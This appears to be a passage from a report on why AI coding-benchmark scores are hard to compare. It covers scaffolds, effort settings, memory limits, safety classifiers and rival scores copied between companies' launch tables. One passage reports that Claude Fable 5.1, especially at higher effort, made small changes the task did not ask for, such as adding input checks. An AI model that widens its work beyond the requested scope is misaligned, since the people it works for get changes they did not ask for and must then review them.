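OpenAI also gave GPT-5 a special instruction on SWE-bench Verified, a short prompt that stressed checking solutions thoroughly. OpenAI disclosed this in its chart's caption and added that the same prompt had not helped o3. That makes the comparison between the two models fairer, since o3's lower score does not seem to come from the lack of this prompt. Another prompt might still have suited o3 better.

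OpenAI did not name the rest of GPT-5's scaffold. The SWE-bench team (2025) wrote that OpenAI used Agentless, but this is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own description. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 made 45% fewer tool calls than o3 on the benchmark and scored about the same with two tool-calling formats. Agentless gives the model no tools to call, so OpenAI probably used another scaffold, or at least a heavily modified version of Agentless.

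The SWE-bench team also ran GPT-5 in its own minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of $3 and 250 steps per task. Claude Opus 4 scored highest of the three models compared, and GPT-5 did about as well as Claude Sonnet 4. In the companies' own announcements, GPT-5's 74.9% had been higher than the single-attempt score of either Claude model. The scaffold may not be the only reason for the change in order, because the SWE-bench team left GPT-5 at its default medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI had set it to high. A tight step limit would have favored GPT-5, which solved few additional tasks after 30 steps, while Sonnet 4 kept solving more until about step 100.

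## The 2026 launch tables, and tests with a common scaffold

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because of problems with the benchmark itself, not with scaffolds. OpenAI had engineers review 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. Every leading model it tested could also recite details of some tasks or their fixes, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. Anthropic still published a SWE-bench Verified score in June but left it out in September, when its main table consisted mostly of newer tests.

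### Anthropic's default settings

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives the default test conditions in a note under its main table. Anthropic ran the model at maximum effort (the setting for how much it reasons), kept the standard sampling settings and averaged five trials. It took most scores for other companies' models from those companies' system cards or from public leaderboards.

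The defaults do not include a scaffold, because Anthropic chose one for each benchmark. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it switched from Terminus 2 to mini-SWE-agent and reported its models at high effort instead of maximum. It explained that Terminus 2 ran out of time 2.7 times as often at one effort setting because of how it waits for commands to finish.

Fable 5 scored 84.3%. The table gives 83.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, labeled as a run in Codex CLI, OpenAI's own coding tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70.7% has a similar label for Google's tool, so readers can see that the row mixes three scaffolds. The card also gives two scores for GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent: 81% from Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, and 83% from Anthropic's own run. Anthropic used the highest of the three GPT-5.5 scores in its table, the least flattering choice for its own model. The two mini-SWE-agent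 runs used the same effort setting but differed by two points, more than Fable 5's 0.9-point lead over GPT-5.5 in the table.

Differences between the computers may explain part of that gap. If a program needs more memory than the test allows, it can crash even when the model's work is good. Anthropic let tasks use up to three times the normal memory before its system could shut them down. In September it wrote that earlier versions of Terminal-Bench had been very sensitive to time limits and computing resources. Version 4.0 largely fixes this with longer time limits and, for a few tasks, more memory and processing power.

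Some online commenters suspected that Meta had raised the resource limits for its Muse Spark model's Terminal-Bench score without disclosing it. Osmani, who reported the suspicion, called it a community observation, not an audited finding, and asked for scores to be published with the exact scaffold and resource limits. Anthropic disclosed that it had raised a limit.

Fable 5's safeguards also affected its scores. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Mythos 5, for a small group of approved partners, and as Fable 5, for everyone. Fable 5 has extra software that detects requests about risky subjects such as cybersecurity. When this software intervened on Terminal-Bench, the older Claude Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the attempt. This happened in 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Mythos 5 scored 3.7 points higher than Fable 5.

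Outside testers had the same problem. They usually reach a model through the company's API, which does not switch to Opus 4.8 by default. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows from the software company Zapier, Fable 5 got zero on any task that the safeguards interrupted. Anthropic does not say how many tasks were interrupted. Fable 5's score of about 17% may be a fair guide for customers, who have the same safeguards, but it probably understates what the underlying model can do.

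### Four DeepSWE scores in one week

In the first days of September 2026, four companies announced new models and reported their scores on the DeepSWE v1.1 benchmark. Anthropic reported 67.4% for Claude Fable 5.1, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra and Meta 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3.

DeepSWE has 113 programming tasks in five languages. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, people wrote the tasks for the benchmark, so no existing fix could have been in a model's training data. One task is to extend a small programming language so that users can take every second or third item from a list. The solutions need about 5.5 times as much code as those in SWE-bench Pro. The standard scaffold is mini-SWE-agent. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its overall ratings.

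The top three scores are within 1.7 points of each other, or about two tasks. The standard error of a single run is about four points at this level, so the scores do not show which of the three models is best. Fable 5.1 is eight points, or about nine tasks, behind Muse Spark 1.3, and that gap is less likely to be due to chance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 offers a partial explanation. DeepSWE's hidden tests often fit a single reference solution, and Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 sometimes failed them by doing more than the task asked, such as adding input checks. Anthropic does not say how many failures this caused or whether other models lost points this way.

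The effort setting may have made this worse. On FrontierCode, a benchmark that penalizes changes outside the scope of a task, Fable 5.1 scored highest at medium effort. At higher settings it solved more problems correctly but also made more small, unrequested changes, so its score fell. If something similar happened on DeepSWE, Anthropic's default of maximum effort may have lowered the score.

The scaffold could also have played a part, but Anthropic does not name the one it used for DeepSWE. The card also gives no DeepSWE score for any older Claude model. Google's table lists Claude Opus 5 at 74.0%, according to the software company Vellum. If Anthropic had run Opus 5 in its own setup, readers could see whether that setup gives lower scores than the public leaderboard. Anthropic did make this check on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Opus 5 scored 52.3% in its test and 51.8% on the leaderboard,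 and Fable 5 scored 42.0% and 44.5%. The two setups seem to agree fairly well.

Meta's score had no outside check at first. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) noted that it was still missing from DeepSWE's public leaderboard on September 4, two days after the launch.

### Where the rivals' scores come from

Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, argued that the four DeepSWE scores do not come from one controlled experiment, although they look like entries on one leaderboard. He made the same point about the companies' tables comparing their new models with older rivals. A company usually tests its own model and copies the other scores from several sources.

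Google and Meta openly state that the scores in their tables come from several sources. According to Marie's description of their methodology pages, both took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard run by the company Datacurve. For other benchmarks, Google used the scores that companies had reported for their own models, unless it noted an exception. Meta chose among its own tests, official leaderboards and other companies' reports.

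For OpenAI's table, Marie inferred the source of the scores from matching numbers. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 row in the GPT-6 Astra table contains the same four scores as Anthropic's table: 55.8%, 42.0%, 52.3% and 37.3%. The Fable 5.1 system card supports his inference. The public leaderboard has slightly different scores for Fable 5 and Opus 5, so OpenAI almost certainly copied Anthropic's figures. The row therefore compares OpenAI's own test of GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's tests of Claude in Claude Code and a leaderboard result for the older GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex.

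Marie thinks copying a rival's published score can be better than running the test again in a scaffold that the company has tuned badly for that rival, if the company names its source and the test conditions really are the same. He objects that companies often treat the models unequally. The new model may get the latest scaffold, the highest effort setting and a careful search for good settings, while its rivals' older scores may come from lower effort or someone else's setup.

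The companies' written rules address part of this problem. For the first Muse Spark, Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology* promised to use the better of each rival's own reported score and Meta's reproduction, with every model at its highest effort. For coding and agent tests, Meta relied mainly on the reported scores. In its notes on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Google (2026) also preferred rivals' results at maximum reasoning, but used the best available result when there wasn't one at that setting. These rules make it less likely that a company will make a rival look weak by running it badly, but they cannot ensure that everyone ran the same version of the test.

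Marie's most striking examples are two benchmarks on which Claude Opus 5's scores differ widely between Anthropic's table and the one on Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* page. A third benchmark, GDPval-AA v2, is a useful contrast.

| Claude Opus 5 on | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, with partial credit | 75.4% | 68.3% |
| AutomationBench | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GDPval-AA v2 (a rating, not a percentage) | 1824 | 1824 |

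OSWorld 2.0 tests whether an agent can operate a Linux desktop through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Anthropic reports 75.4% for Opus 5, from a new run after the benchmark's creators corrected some tasks in August, and warns against comparing this score with scores on earlier versions. Meta lists 68.3% for Opus 5 without saying which version the score comes from, but it was probably an earlier one. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 66.9% in Meta's table, 1.4 points behind Opus 5, but the gap grows to 8.5 points if someone uses Anthropic's figure instead.

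The AutomationBench gap probably has a similar cause. Anthropic's figure comes from the official leaderboard, which uses a private set of tasks. Meta does not say which tasks it used, and its score of 46.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol is also far higher than Anthropic's 19.6%. Marie lists the benchmark version as a possible cause, along with the scaffold, tools, budgets and scoring. In these two cases, a difference in the test itself seems a more likely cause than a difference in the scaffold.

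The GDPval-AA ratings agree because Artificial Analysis runs all the models itself. It gives each one a shell and a web browser, assigns it professional tasks such as preparing a spreadsheet, and compares the results blind. Marie considers this kind of copying proper.

Anthropic's own system cards contain a clearer case of a scaffold effect. OfficeQA Pro is a benchmark of questions about old US Treasury documents. In June Anthropic listed Fable 5 at 57.9%, a result from the benchmark's maker, Databricks, which had given the model the documents as images. In September Anthropic supplied them as extracted text, and Mythos 5, the same model without the extra safeguards, scored 67.1%. The newer Fable 5.1 scored 69.0% with the extracted text. Most of the 11-point difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 probably came from the format of the documents.

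### One scaffold for every model

Several outside groups avoid mixing scores from different scaffolds by running every model in the same one. SWE-bench's maintainers use mini-SWE-agent, which gives models only a Linux shell, for their "bash-only" ranking. Vals AI, a company that tests models, also uses it for its SWE-bench leaderboard, which has results for more than 80 models. The leaderboard also includes results for a few models run in commercial coding tools.

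| Model | Company's own score | Vals AI, mini-SWE-agent | Vals AI, company's own tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 88.6% | 85.8% (Claude Code) |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 82.6% | 76.4% (Codex) |
| GPT-5 | 74.9% (477 tasks) | 69.0% | – |

Both Claude models scored the same in Vals AI's test as in Anthropic's. Whatever scaffold Anthropic used, it gave these models no visible advantage over a plain shell on this benchmark. GPT-5 scored about six points lower than in OpenAI's announcement, and the omitted tasks can explain only part of that gap. Vals AI uses each company's default settings except for the token limit, so lower effort is a likely cause of the rest, as in the SWE-bench team's own test of GPT-5. OpenAI's special prompt and scaffold may also have raised OpenAI's score.

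Results from the same scaffold can be quite consistent between testers. GPT-5 Mini scored 60.8% at Vals AI and 59.9% in the SWE-bench maintainers' ranking, a difference of four or five tasks. But a common scaffold changes over time. The first version of mini-SWE-agent read the model's commands from ordinary text, while the second uses structured tool calls and no longer sets the temperature to zero. The maintainers warn that scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

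Epoch AI changed its scaffold even more in February 2026, when it upgraded the software, the test environments and the token limits. It then retested the most important models. Epoch AI reports on its SWE-bench page that scores rose significantly, and the page's main graph now leaves out the older results. The models were the same, so a reader who compared old and new scores could mistake the effect of the upgrade for progress in AI.

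A common scaffold does not solve the problems that led OpenAI to abandon the benchmark. The 59.4% that reviewers found faulty comes to 82 tasks, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible even for the best model or a human. Yet Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in Vals AI's test, failing only 15 of the 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82. Perhaps some were easier than OpenAI thought, but it is also plausible that the model had memorized the original fixes. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

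### Models and their own tools

Companies can train their models to work with particular tools, so a plain shell might understate what a model can do in its maker's product. Vals AI accepts that a better scaffold may exist for any given model, but prefers to treat all models alike.

Its own results do not show the expected disadvantage. Opus 4.8 scored 2.8 points lower in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, which could be chance. GPT-5.5 scored 6.2 points lower in Codex, which is less likely to be chance. But the runs in the companies' tools were much shorter and cheaper. Opus 4.8 took about two minutes and $0.67 per task in Claude Code, against more than nine minutes and $1.92 in mini-SWE-agent. GPT-5.5 cost about half as much in Codex as in mini-SWE-agent and took about a quarter of the time. The effort settings may have differed, so these results do not show that the companies' tools are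 worse.

GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Codex and 81% and 83% in mini-SWE-agent, which suggests that Codex gives it a small advantage at most. The earlier tests of Claude in Claude Code gave mixed results, so a company's own tool may help only on some kinds of work.

Many customers run models in third-party scaffolds, so companies also have a reason to make their models work well there. Willison quotes Meta's announcement of Muse Spark 1.2, which mentions an effort "to maximize harness compatibility". The more companies train for this, the less a common scaffold should disadvantage any one model.

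In the autumn of 2026, the ranking of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol depended little on whose scaffold they used. Opus 5 led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where each model ran in its maker's tool. It also led in Proximal's scaffold on FrontierSWE v2, a set of very long engineering tasks, by 0.52 to 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the coding company Cursor's scaffold, on Cursor's own benchmark, it led by only 70.0% to 67.2%. The tasks differed as well as the scaffolds, so it is hard to tell how much each affected the size of the lead. In Meta's table, however, GPT-5.6 Sol led on the older Terminal-Bench 2.1, by 88.8% to 86.7%.

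Epoch AI has tried to reduce the disadvantage without giving up a common scaffold. It gives every model a shell, an editing tool in Anthropic's style and a patching tool in OpenAI's style. In February it added results from Claude Code and Codex. In March it had to add safeguards to keep its own tools from replacing those built into Codex.

Products such as Codex also change often, so the tool's name may not be enough to identify the scaffold. Snorkel AI, which runs a leaderboard for models in their makers' tools, lists the version number beside each score. GPT-6 Astra ran at very high effort in Codex 0.153.3 and at medium effort in Codex 0.159.2, so the scaffold differs between those two scores as well as the effort level.
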